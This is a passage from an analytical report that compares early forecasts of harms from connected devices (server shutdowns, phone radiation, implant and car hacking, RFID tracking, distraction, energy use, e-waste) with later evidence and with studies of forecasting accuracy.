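Safety does not explain well why Google ended support for its older Nest thermostats. Google stopped sending them security updates and removed owners' remote control, but the thermostats still send diagnostic logs. Consumer Reports' *The Last Hurrah* calls the problem urgent and says manufacturers should explain how to run an unsupported device securely. If safety were the reason, Google would probably have cut the connection completely or shown owners how to do it. The cost of maintaining old hardware is a more convincing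 explanation, and it is a fair reason to end support after more than a decade.

Selling a product without mentioning that cost is harder to defend. Consumer Reports' *How to Build Long-Lived Connected Products* (2025) recommends that manufacturers include future cloud and bandwidth costs in the price and print the minimum support period on the package. Products would become more expensive, but buyers could at least compare them.

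### Remedies

Disclosure seems to have helped with phones. Over the past decade, stated support periods for smartphones have risen from two or three years to seven, which Consumer Reports attributes to competition. People replace phones often and read reviews before they buy. They may pay less attention when buying a light switch, and someone who moves into a furnished house doesn't choose the switches.

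The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 898 (Weber Pierson)* (2026) describes a version of Senate Bill 898 that would require manufacturers to support connected products for at least five years and disclose the support period before purchase. A committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 898* (2026).

The effect of such a rule would depend on when the five years began. If they ran from the last sale of each model, Revolv's hubs would have had to work until 2019, and Belkin would still have owed support for 10 of its 27 models when it closed the service. If they ran from each model's launch, late buyers would get much less protection. Under either version, Google could have retired the thermostats when it did. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will normally require at least five years of security fixes, but a manufacturer can keep a device secure and still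 close its app.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people access to the data their connected products generate and lets them pass it to another company. Like the right that Zittrain proposed, this access doesn't keep a product working. A Wemo owner could take away a record of when the heater was on, but the record wouldn't restore control of the heater.

Repair laws have a similar weakness. The Fair Repair Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give people access to the parts, tools and information needed to mend nearly all electronics, according to Fund for the Public Interest's *Tackling the e-waste crisis through the Right to Repair*. That would help with a cracked screen or a worn-out battery, but Insteon's hubs were undamaged and had lost their server. Many customers wanted the company to release its source code, but Stacey on IoT pointed out that a new operator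 would also have to pay for servers, write updates and rebuild the links to Alexa and Google. Colorado campaigners now want a "right to update" added to the state's repair laws.

Matter, a common standard backed by Apple, Google, Amazon and Samsung, lets certified locks, lights and heating equipment work with any certified hub, so a household can replace a failed hub and keep its other devices. In the invented example, this cut the cost of losing a supplier from $560 to $140. Matter doesn't help with devices that people already own, and manufacturers have to adopt it. Belkin planned Matter-compatible Wemo products, but Volvoikar reports that the effort stalled.

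Another remedy is to design devices that work without the manufacturer's server. The best evidence for it comes from Belkin's shutdown of its Wemo cloud service on 31 January 2026. Wemo products that depended on the cloud lost their connected functions, but four others kept working because they use Thread, a wireless standard for household networks, and Apple's system can control them inside the home. Such a design would also have helped Insteon's customers. A minimum support period could not have protected them once the company had no money to pay for servers.

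## Radiation, distraction, hacked implants and electronic waste

People notice immediately when their thermostat's app stops working, but they cannot tell whether a phone has raised their risk of cancer or whether the earphones they threw away started a fire at a waste plant. Only health, accident and waste statistics can reveal harms like these, and they are sometimes too coarse to do so.

### Radiation

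Lorenz Hilty's team in Switzerland put radio waves at the top of its results. Everyone agreed that strong radio waves damage the body by heating it. According to the team, this damage occurs when tissue absorbs more than 100 watts per kilogram, and safety limits kept mobile phones to 2. It was unclear whether weaker waves do harm in some other way. In the Zurich sleep experiment, only the pulsed signal had a measurable effect on people's brain waves, and nobody could explain why. The team added that fear of radiation can cause real symptoms.

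In 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) commissioned a series of reviews of research on radiofrequency fields and health. Thirteen have appeared, written by 85 scientists (Elwood and Karipidis, 2026, *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme*). *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024) is the review that covers brain tumours, and it draws on 63 articles about people in 22 countries. In the table below, a relative risk of 1 means that regular phone users developed the tumour as often as other people, and 1.10 means 10 per cent more often. The interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

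| Tumour | Relative risk for phone users | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Glioma, a brain cancer | 1.01 | 0.89 to 1.13 |
| Meningioma, in the lining of the brain | 0.92 | 0.82 to 1.02 |
| Acoustic neuroma, on the hearing nerve | 1.03 | 0.85 to 1.24 |
| Pituitary tumours | 0.81 | 0.61 to 1.06 |
| Salivary gland tumours | 0.91 | 0.78 to 1.06 |
| Brain tumours in children and young adults | 1.06 | 0.74 to 1.51 |

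For the three most studied tumours, the risk did not rise with years of phone use, hours of calls or number of calls. Some earlier studies had found increases, but they relied on patients' and healthy people's memories of how much they had used their phones, which are unreliable. National cancer figures are also evidence against the largest of these increases, because many more people would have developed glioma if ten years of phone use raised the risk by more than half.

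A second review led by Karipidis found no link with leukaemia, lymphoma or cancers of the thyroid and mouth, according to ARPANSA (2025), the Australian radiation agency where he works. The evidence on these other cancers is weaker, and the reviewers had low or very low confidence in it.

The animal results point the other way. Another of the commissioned reviews, *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, rated it highly certain that exposure increased gliomas and a rare heart tumour in male rats. Critics objected that the review stressed isolated positive findings and was too lenient towards two flawed studies. The reviewers warned that, because nobody knows how radio waves would cause cancer, it is unclear which measure of a rat's exposure to compare with a person's. The best-known animal study, a US government project that cost more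 than $30 million, reported "clear evidence" of cancer in rats. In January 2026 a Japanese team that had repeated part of it reported no "reproducible" effect on cancer or genetic damage in male rats, according to Microwave News (2026).

Critics have also questioned the reviewers' independence. Microwave News' *Decoding New WHO–ICNIRP Cancer Review* (2024) points out that many of those who reviewed the human cancer studies have close ties to the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection, whose exposure limits most countries use. Karipidis is a member of the commission, and he and Elwood both worked on the human cancer reviews they later summarised. These ties could affect how reviewers select and grade studies, which requires judgement, but they don't change the tumour counts in the original studies.

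### "No effect found" and "no effect"

*The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025) goes further, asserting that the reviews "provide no assurance of safety". This criticism is fair for many of the topics, because a study that is too small can miss a real effect.

A study that finds no effect from phones can rule out a substantial danger only if it includes enough cases. Suppose researchers expect 20 tumours in a group of phone users if phones are harmless, and they count exactly 20. Such counts vary by chance, and the 95 per cent interval around this one runs from about 12 to 31, so the true risk could still be 54 per cent higher than normal. If the researchers expected 2,000 tumours and counted 2,000, the interval would shrink to about 4 per cent either way.

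The pooled result for glioma is closer to the second case, though its interval still includes an increase of 13 per cent. If six people in 100,000 normally develop the disease each year, that increase would mean less than one extra case per 100,000 a year.

An average can also hide a larger risk to a few people. In New Zealand the glioma rate fell slightly between 1995 and 2020, while phones became almost universal. Elwood and Karipidis say that these figures reasonably exclude a 15 per cent increase across all users. The total would rise by the same amount if the most heavily exposed tenth of the population had 2.5 times the normal risk and everyone else had the normal risk:

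0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.15

If the risk to that tenth doubled, the total would rise by only 10 per cent, which might not show up in the national figures. But the pooled studies compared heavy callers with light ones and found no increase in risk.

The grading system adds to the confusion. It reserves "high" confidence for controlled experiments, so the best possible grade for observational studies of people is "moderate", which is the grade given to the brain tumour evidence. A "low" or "very low" grade usually means the studies were small, poor or contradictory, and readers can infer little from it about whether the danger exists.

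The reviews also leave a gap in the area that most worried the Swiss team, which expected people to carry many transmitters on their bodies and to expose others who had not agreed to it. Karipidis and colleagues reviewed studies of phones held to the head, fixed transmitters and equipment at work. They had moderate certainty that fixed transmitters do not increase childhood leukaemia, but they found no eligible study of brain tumours or leukaemia in adults living nearby. No study had measured a person's combined exposure from all sources.

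The fear that phones cause brain tumours was therefore a false alarm, with moderate certainty. The wider warning about long-term damage is still unsettled, because the Swiss team thought such damage might take 20 or 30 years to appear, or until about 2033. The team's remark about fear has held up fairly well, since experiments on volunteers gave high or moderate confidence that the radiation itself did not cause symptoms.

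Official conclusions are slow to arrive. The Star's *No link between mobile phones and brain cancer, WHO-backed study says* (2024) said the WHO's overall assessment was expected in early 2025, but the organisation was still preparing it in July 2026. Its cancer agency, IARC, has classed radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic" since 2011 and plans to review them again by 2029, according to KEMF (2026), a German centre for research on electromagnetic fields. The meetings IARC (2026) has announced up to October 2027 cover cannabis smoking, lead and cadmium, not radio waves.

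### Implants and cars

The Swiss team also listed active implants until the risk filter removed them. It feared that an implant might leak substances into the body, press on the surrounding tissue or expose it to radio waves. Elsewhere in the study, the team warned that computer criminals would be able to control physical processes, but it did not consider that a criminal might take over an implant.

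In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), security researchers Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues examined a defibrillator that had come onto the American market in 2003. The device shocks the heart out of dangerous rhythms and also works as a pacemaker. Such implants were already common. American patients received 2.6 million pacemakers and defibrillators between 1990 and 2002, according to Lee's lecture on the experiment, also titled *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*.

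Doctors adjust an implanted defibrillator by radio, with a programming machine held near the patient. Halperin and colleagues recorded these signals with an oscilloscope, worked out part of the code, and then sent their own commands from a software radio, a transmitter controlled by a computer. According to *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Denning, Kohno and Fu, 2008), they could read the patient's name and diagnosis, turn off treatment, and make the device induce fibrillation, a chaotic and often fatal heart rhythm. They worked at close range and did not test the attacks on a patient.

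Locking an implant is difficult because an implant that rejects strangers also rejects an ambulance doctor who has to change its settings. Denning and colleagues proposed that patients wear a second device that makes the implant ignore commands from unknown sources. In an emergency, a doctor takes the device off, and the implant then accepts commands from anyone. This protects patients from a stranger on a train, but not from someone who can remove the device while the patient is asleep.

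Cars followed a similar course. In 2010 researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, plugged a computer into a car's diagnostic socket and disabled its brakes. A year later they showed that an attacker could break into a car's computers without touching the car. In July 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek interfered with a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a motorway, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days.

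In a 2017 recall, the US Food and Drug Administration approved new software for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers, and in 2019 Medtronic recalled some older insulin pumps. Both times, the agency said it knew of no patient harmed by an attacker.

There seems to have been no confirmed injury from a malicious attack on an implant or a moving car outside a laboratory or demonstration. Thieves do attack car electronics, but they do it to steal the car.

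### Wrong, early or heeded

The absence of victims doesn't settle whether the researchers were right, because manufacturers may have removed the danger in time. Four explanations are possible, and each predicts different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Wrong: hardly anyone wants to hurt people this way | No injuries even among people whose devices stayed vulnerable for years |
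| Early: attackers will come when it pays or becomes easier | Threats and failed attempts that grow more frequent |
| Heeded: repairs stopped the attacks | Attacks on unrepaired devices and few on repaired ones |
| Unnoticed: attacks happened but looked like illness or a fault | Signs of tampering when investigators examine devices after unexplained deaths and crashes |

Repairs probably aren't the main reason there are no known attacks on these implants. Vulnerable implants were in use both at the time of the defibrillator experiment and nine years later, when the pacemaker update came out, and nobody is known to have attacked even the devices that manufacturers had not yet repaired.

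Lack of motive is a better explanation. A botnet operator can sell access to the same hijacked cameras to one customer after another. Someone who wants to kill a particular heart patient has to study the equipment and get close, and could usually find an easier method. But if technology let a criminal reach thousands of patients over the internet, extortion might become a motive.

These warnings therefore remain unresolved. The experiments proved that the attacks were possible, and manufacturers responded, most clearly in the Jeep case, where the attacker could have been anywhere in the country. To find out how much the repairs achieved, investigators would need to routinely examine implants and car computers after suspicious deaths, and publish the number of failed attacks as well as injuries.

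### Radio tags in clothing

In *Pervasive Computing* (2005), Hilty expected radio tags to become important in daily life soon and used them as his test case for precaution. Privacy campaigners feared that shops would leave the tags in clothes active after the sale and use them to recognise returning customers. In SWAMI's story, which takes this idea further, a gang finds a woman's flat through the tag in her blouse.

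Clothing chains adopted tags in large numbers, mostly to count stock and speed up the checkout. The tracking that campaigners feared does not seem to have become common, and they may deserve some of the credit. When they called for a boycott of Benetton in 2003, the company replied that it was only studying the technology. Engineers gave the main tag standard a "kill" command that permanently disables a tag, and in 2009 the European Commission recommended that shops deactivate tags at the checkout unless the customer wanted to keep them or the privacy risk was low.

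Shops also found that phones were better than tags for tracking shoppers. A tag without a battery works only within a few metres of a reader, and its number means little to anyone who lacks the shop's records. Phones send out their own signals, and their owners carry them everywhere. In 2015 the FTC brought a case against Nomi Technologies, which tracked shoppers through their phones' Wi-Fi signals, for misleading them about how to opt out.

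Forecasters therefore partly foresaw tracking in shops. They expected shops to track customers through tags on goods rather than through phones. This error mattered because a shop that removed every tag at the till could still track its customers' phones.

### Distraction

Weiser expected computers in the background to be calming, but Hilty and colleagues were less hopeful. They considered stress from distraction a considerable risk in their average scenario and could not say what would happen in the high-tech one. They argued that in a world with so many devices, the devices would have to be unobtrusive, or stress would rise with each one a person used.

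Experiments support the basic complaint about distraction. In 2015 Cary Stothart, Ainsley Mitchum and Courtney Yehnert gave students a tedious task that required constant attention. The students made more mistakes when their phones received a call or message, even though they did not answer it.

In a randomised trial published in 2025, Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks while keeping calls and text messages. On average, participants became better at sustaining attention and reported better mental health. The trial is stronger evidence than a survey, which can't show whether phones distract people or distractible people use phones more. But the participants knew the internet was blocked, so they may have expected to feel better, and they often failed to keep the block in place.

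Researchers disagree most about whether a silent phone does any harm. In 2017 Adrian Ward and colleagues reported that people did worse on tests of memory and reasoning with their phone on the desk than with it in another room. Others have had trouble repeating this result, and analyses that combine the experiments find either a small effect or none. There is good evidence that phones interrupt people, but it does not show that they permanently damage attention.

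The clearest physical harm comes from distracted driving. Hilty and colleagues warned that any system that distracted drivers would be dangerous. American authorities counted 3,275 deaths in crashes involving distracted drivers in 2023. That figure includes crashes in which passengers or food distracted the driver, and police recorded phone use in only a minority of cases. Drivers also have good reason not to admit to using a phone, so the true number of deaths due to phones could be higher or lower than recorded.

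Distraction counts as a foreseen harm because the Swiss team foresaw it, although Weiser did not. How much harm it does is unsettled, and almost all the evidence concerns phones, so it is of little use for judging thermostats and doorbells.

### Electricity

The most detailed environmental estimates come from Köhler and Erdmann (2004), in *Expected Environmental Impacts of Pervasive Computing*, who worked from the same Swiss study. They calculated how much extra electricity four million Swiss households would use by 2012 if some of them connected their appliances. Dividing their totals by the number of connected homes gives a figure that is easier to test:

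| Scenario | Homes connected | Extra electricity a year | Per connected home | Constant power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 250 GWh | 625 kWh | 71 watts |
| Average | 30% | 1,000 GWh | 833 kWh | 95 watts |
| High-tech | 90% | 3,000 GWh | 833 kWh | 95 watts |

These figures now look high for ordinary smart objects. In 2017 the European Union limited most household devices to 3 watts while on standby and connected to a network, and in 2025 it lowered the limit to 2 watts. At 3 watts each, a home would need 32 devices on standby to reach 95 watts. Televisions, home servers and routers use more, but many homes had those anyway.

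Köhler and Erdmann had predicted that manufacturers would make battery-powered devices efficient, because customers dislike charging them, but would neglect devices that plug into the wall. The European limits gave manufacturers a reason to improve those too. Of the warnings discussed here, this one seems the most likely to have been heeded, although many others also gave it. Measuring how much energy the rules saved would require comparing the standby power of the same products in countries with and without a limit.

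It is harder to tell how much power smart objects use outside the home. The International Energy Agency estimated that data networks used 260 to 360 terawatt-hours in 2022, or 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. That estimate doesn't separate doorbell cameras from films streamed to laptops, which use the same cables and masts. Smart controls may also save energy. Köhler and Erdmann cited an estimate that electronic heating controls in existing Western European buildings could save 3 to 6 per cent of total energy consumption, but warned that people often use such savings for more comfort or travel. It is still unclear whether smart objects have raised or lowered energy use overall.

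### Waste

Köhler and Erdmann's waste estimates assumed wide use of products that mostly did not catch on. If radio tags of a tenth of a gram replaced the barcode on all 200 billion packages sold in Germany each year, they would produce 20,000 tonnes of waste. If four in five Swiss people wore jackets with built-in electronics, they would throw away about 6,000 tonnes of them a year. Most food packages still carry a printed barcode, and electronic jackets are still rare.

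One of their calculations also exaggerated the danger by counting the full weight of each tag, much of which would burn away harmlessly in the furnace. Tags on 200-gram glass jars come to 500 grams per tonne of glass, while the German limit for metals such as copper is 5 grams per tonne.

They were much better at predicting how people would dispose of the waste incorrectly. They expected people to put small objects in the ordinary rubbish without recognising them as electronic, so that recyclers would lose the metals. They also mentioned that batteries in clothing could catch fire. Almost a quarter of the world's electronic waste, some 14 million tonnes a year, now ends up in household rubbish, according to Recovery Worldwide's *E-waste experts urge public*. In a survey cited in Recovery Worldwide's *International E-Waste Day 2026 targets "Fast Tech"*, 36 per cent of companies that handle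 electronic waste reported a battery fire in the past year. Disposable vapes, wireless earphones and small toys are the typical causes.

The *Global E-waste Monitor 2024*, a United Nations report, counted 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, 82 per cent more than in 2010. According to Embedded Artistry's *The Global E-Waste Monitor 2024 Report*, small equipment made up 20.4 million tonnes of the total, and recyclers are known to have handled only 12 per cent of that. ITU, which helped produce the UN report, puts the annual cost to people and the environment at $78 billion and expects 82 million tonnes of waste in 2030.

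Smart objects probably account for little of this waste. The Monitor sorts waste by type of equipment, so it puts connected and ordinary ovens in the same category, and it leaves out electronics in cars. As a rough estimate, if each of the 21 billion connected devices in use at the end of 2025 contains half a kilogram of added electronics and lasts five years, owners would discard 2.1 million tonnes a year, or about 3 per cent of the 2022 total. Doubling the assumed weight would raise the share to about 7 per cent.

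That calculation leaves out the Swiss team's "virtual wear-out", the early scrapping of goods that still work. If a household replaces a 60-kilogram refrigerator five years early because its software has stopped working, the chip causes far more waste than its own weight. No waste statistics record why the owner threw the refrigerator away, so the share of the world's waste that smart objects cause is still unknown. The disposal of electronics in ordinary rubbish, however, counts as a foreseen harm.

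## Forecasts and outcomes compared

The table below compares fifteen harms on the same questions. "Partly" means the forecasters got some of it right. Good evidence of actual harm is lacking for the last three rows, so "yes" there means only that the forecasters described the danger clearly.

| Harm | Named? | How it arises? | Who suffers? | How large? | When? | Verdict | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
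| Companies watch their customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Foreseen | Late: regulators |
| New fees after the sale | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Foreseen | Hardly |
| Products that work with only one supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Foreseen | Late: the Matter standard |
| Distraction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Foreseen | Partly: laws on phones at the wheel |
| Small electronics in household rubbish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too high | No | Foreseen | Too little |
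| Hijacked devices attack strangers | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | In part | Late: password laws from 2020 |
| Resale of driving and location data | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | In part | Late: lawsuits |
| A partner spies through shared devices | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | In part | Partly: alerts for tracking tags |
| Server closure | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | In part | Hardly: some refunds |
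| Software support shorter than the product's life | Yes | Partly | Partly | Roughly | No | In part | Late: EU rules from 2027 |
| Shops track customers | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | In part | Yes, but only against tags |
| A partner uses heating, lights or locks for control | No | – | – | – | – | Missed | A few courts |
| Brain tumours from phones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | After 20 to 30 years | False alarm | Safety limits already existed |
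| Attacks on implants and cars | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Open | Yes: recalls and new software |
| Electricity used by connected appliances | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too high | By 2012 | Open | Yes: EU limits on standby power |

Twelve of these harms happened. Forecasters foresaw five, partly foresaw six and missed one. Of the six they partly foresaw, they were wrong about how the harm would happen in four and about who would be harmed in three. They were wrong about both for software support. They rarely predicted how large a harm would be or when it would happen.

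These counts depend on how one divides the harms, so none of them is a hit rate. For example, counting spying on a partner and controlling a partner as a single harm reduces the number of missed harms to zero.

### What each kind of forecast did well

Essays were best at predicting harms that depended on power and motive. Zittrain reasoned from a patent case to what manufacturers could do to products after selling them, and the Zurich survey explained why an insurer would want to monitor drivers. Neither needed field data. But an essay reflects its writer's interests, and Weiser cared much more about attention than about profit.

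Scenario writers had to decide who was at home and who could open which door, and this led SWAMI's team to notice that a son might deceive his father's security system. The team also checked its stories against press reports, which kept most of its villains similar to familiar kinds of criminals.

Expert panels listed the widest range of possible harms. The Swiss workshops even came up with "e-doping", in which people use body monitors to push themselves past their physical limits. The process was weakest afterwards, when a small team had to merge and rank the entries.

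Attack experiments showed which attacks were possible, but not whether anyone would want to carry them out. Halperin's team could make a defibrillator induce a fatal heart rhythm, but no such attack on a patient has come to light. Only internet scans, which lie outside the forecast sample, counted vulnerable devices, though Cui and Stolfo's figures were highest in different regions from those where Mirai later spread.

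In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) similarly found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

### Six candidate patterns

Forecasters considered bystanders near a device but overlooked distant ones harmed by products that keep working for their owners. Langheinrich worried about pedestrians, Bellotti and Sellen about visitors, and the Swiss team about people exposed to their neighbours' radio waves. Until 2015, hardly anyone in the sample considered that a working camera might help to attack a stranger on another continent. The evidence for this pattern comes mainly from botnets and from the fraud that criminals commit through hijacked television boxes, which are closely related.

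Forecasters expected authorised misuse by institutions but missed how people who live together could use devices to control one another. Weiser feared misuse by employers, and the American intelligence analysts feared misuse by care homes. Hilty and colleagues thought patients might feel watched and helpless, especially if a health insurer had pressed them into being monitored. At home, the forecasters mostly described pranks and embarrassments. Slupska's review of forty papers on smart home security found much the same gap in a separate body of work, so the evidence for this pattern is stronger than for the one about bystanders.

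Forecasters fully foresaw new fees and incompatible products but foresaw botnets only in part, so the claim that lawful business decisions drew less notice than attacks fails. Hilty and colleagues even expected a "winner takes it all" market, in which buyers could no longer choose among suppliers. But they and others neglected the possibility that a company would lose interest or run out of money. Forecasters expected companies to exploit their control over products, and seldom expected them to abandon those products. The best evidence for this pattern is the server closures, so it is a finding about one harm more than a general rule.

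Simple faults did more known damage than ingenious attacks in 2016, when Mirai needed only 62 factory logins, though ingenious attacks on single victims may go unnoticed. Abusive partners usually need only a password. But Kimwolf's operators found a clever way around home routers, and Videostrong, according to Google, timed its malware to slip past Google's tests. Once somebody has automated a clever attack, repeating it is as easy as trying a password. Overall, attacks did the most damage where they were easy to repeat, whether or not they were simple to invent. This pattern helps more with ranking dangers than with discovering them, since Stajano and Anderson had already described the underlying weakness in 1999.

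Pervasive computing arrived in a different form from the one most forecasters assessed. Weiser expected cheap devices that people would share like paper. Aylett and Quigley argue that this didn't happen because manufacturers never had an incentive to encourage sharing or let prices fall. They estimate that an Apple II in 1977 cost about £2,400 in 2015 money, similar to the price of an expensive MacBook Air.

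Almost any twenty-year forecast will get the form of a technology wrong, and surveillance, distraction and waste occurred anyway. The error mattered where it led people to take the wrong precaution. For example, shops could disable the tags in clothes and still track customers through their phones. In that case people had guarded against a particular device, and the harm came through a different one. This is the weakest of the patterns worth keeping, because it has only one clear case.

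The last candidate combines two claims: that forecasters named some harms but ranked them too low, and that nobody was responsible for preventing them. The evidence for the ranking claim comes almost entirely from the Swiss filter, which discarded both the attention economy and implants. The feared damage from implants has not become a main finding of later research. One study with mixed results cannot support a pattern, so the ranking claim should be dropped.

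Responsibility has more behind it. Factory passwords, closed servers, rubbish and the doorbell that a departed partner still controlled all lacked anyone with both the power and a sufficient reason to fix them. Hilty and colleagues took the loss of responsibility seriously: it was the only one of their 17 risks to score at least "medium" on all five criteria. But they expected complicated systems to hide the cause of an accident. With Mirai the cause was plain, and manufacturers still had no duty to remove it. Deutsche Telekom, whose own customers lost service, patched its routers quickly. So *known harms persisted where those who could prevent them had neither a duty nor a strong reason to do so.*

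### Studies of forecasting accuracy

Researchers have compared technology forecasts with outcomes for decades. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviews 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely in 1967. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines predictions from the 1990s about warfare in 2020. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extends the method of Fye's team to subjects such as population and the economy.

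| Study | Forecasts checked | What counts as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, 1967 to 2000 | A panel thinks the forecast good and timely | Under 50%; about 80% for computers and communications |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | The event falls within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead; 14% beyond that |
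| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | A tested system, a product on sale or trial use anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | Average score 0.76 out of 1 |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts at least ten years ahead | Usually the same 30% rule | 35%; from 18% for the economy to 41% for population |

The scoring rules explain much of the spread. Suppose someone predicts in 1995 that armies will have a certain robot by 2020, and it appears in 2010. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, the forecast succeeds because the robot exists by the deadline. It fails under the 30 per cent rule, which allows a margin of seven and a half years, because the robot had to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027.

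Forecast accuracy also varied by subject. Kott and Perconti gave forecasts about information technologies an average score of 0.87, and those about physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles, 0.65. They cite Albright's explanation that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. Harms also depend on contracts, motives and household quarrels, so the good record of forecasts about computers may be a poor guide to how well harms can be forecast.

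Comparisons between forecasting methods are less reliable. In Mullins's sample, forecasts that extended numerical trends were right 48 per cent of the time, scenarios 30 per cent and expert judgement 16 per cent. But apart from one later example, the 61 expert forecasts in that comparison came from a single body of work from the 1960s, so the 16 per cent figure may reflect that work more than expert judgement in general.

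Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that commissioned Mullins's study, found in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that old forecasts were often vague, rarely gave a degree of confidence and usually had no simple method to compare against. Without such a comparison, a forecaster can score well by predicting only easy things. The same objection applies to the verdict on company surveillance, because somebody who warned in 2003 that firms would collect more data was making a fairly safe prediction.

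None of these four studies scores harms as a separate category. Mullins's sample includes environmental forecasts, but a forecast can give the correct figure for carbon dioxide without identifying who will suffer. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared without a forecast, so their method cannot show which developments were missed.

*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed fifteen little-known issues that conservationists had flagged in 2009. Five, including microplastic pollution, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. The list includes developments such as synthetic meat as well as threats, so the eleven issues with moderate or widespread effects do not give a hit rate for harms. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts of political change up to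 25 years ahead and found that specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but not changes to national borders.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner checked whether the feared harms were real in 88 cases that critics had called needless alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 to 95 per cent, that the danger was absent. Four cases met both conditions: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the evidence was still unsettled for another third, including mobile phones.

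In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the underlying research used questionable criteria to label uncertain risks as real. This matters because false alarms will look rare if the standard for identifying them is strict enough. Such verdicts can also become outdated. The reviews that now provide moderate certainty about mobile phones and brain tumours came out more than a decade after Hansen and Tickner's assessment.

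### Merton and Collingridge

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why people fail to anticipate the results of what they do:

1. *Ignorance.* They lack the knowledge, and gathering more takes time and effort that they need for other things.
2. *Error.* They assume, for instance, that what worked before will work again.
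3. *Immediate interest.* They want the intended result so much that they don't consider the others.
4. *Basic values.* They feel bound to act in a certain way whatever follows.
5. *Self-defeating prediction.* A published forecast changes what people do, and so changes the outcome.

Of the causes on Merton's list, error fits the laboratories best. Researchers at PARC and EuroPARC tested their inventions among trusting colleagues, and much of what they learned did not carry over to an abusive home. Self-defeating prediction may explain why household devices use only modest standby power. The forecasting consultant John Vanston likewise argues that the best forecasts often fail to come true because somebody acts on them. But Merton's list is broad enough to fit almost any mistake. It also concerns people who did not foresee a harm, so it does not cover a manufacturer who knows the risk of factory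 passwords and keeps using them.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people could easily change a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, industries and habits have grown around it, and change is slow and expensive. He concluded that decision-makers should worry less about perfect forecasts and more about keeping decisions easy to correct. The Swiss team's criterion of irreversibility follows similar reasoning.

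Passwords fit the second half of his dilemma, because California's law took effect when millions of insecure devices were already in people's homes, and it did nothing to change them. They fit the first half badly, because researchers had explained the weakness in 1999 and counted the devices in 2010. Before most smart locks were on sale, advocates for abused women also understood how partners misused technology. Enough knowledge existed early, but it either did not reach the people who could act or gave them no reason to act.

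Remote updates complicate Collingridge's dilemma further. They let a company correct millions of old products overnight, which Collingridge would presumably have welcomed, but Vizio also used them to install tracking software on televisions that people already owned.

### Imagination or action

A miss was a failure to act if a manufacturer or minister who had read the available warnings would have known what to do. By that test, company surveillance, incompatible products, distraction and discarded devices were mainly failures to act. But forecasters failed to imagine that people might use connected lights and locks to control a partner, or that companies might become unable to pay for the servers their products needed.

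People failed to foresee botnets before 2008. After Cui and Stolfo published their count of vulnerable devices in 2010, the risk was known, but people failed to act on it.

Spying by partners falls between the foreseen harms and the missed ones. Domestic violence advocates already knew about it, but the forecasters didn't ask them. An afternoon spent talking to people at a women's shelter might have helped the forecasters more than another panel of engineers.

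All five harms that forecasters fully foresaw happened anyway. This is only weak evidence that warnings are useless, because a harm that a warning prevented would not appear in the record. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, drawn from cases such as asbestos and overfishing, also separates the date of the first credible warning from what authorities did about it. Its editors chose cases in which early warnings went unheeded, so the collection shows that such failures occur outside computing, but not how often.

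### A story fitted to the data?

The most serious objection to these patterns is that they come from one technology and from someone who already knew the outcome. Suppose an analyst tests twenty independent descriptions against fifteen harms, and each description has a one-in-ten chance of seeming to fit by accident. The chance that at least one seems to fit is then 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. The rows here are also not independent, since two concern partners and three concern the collection or sale of data.

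Rewording the patterns makes this problem worse, because each new counterexample can be avoided by narrowing the wording. All six surviving patterns are narrower than the original candidates or worded differently. The European Environment Agency asked its authors to judge cases by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. That instruction helps them judge past decision-makers fairly, but it cannot turn an explanation into a prediction.

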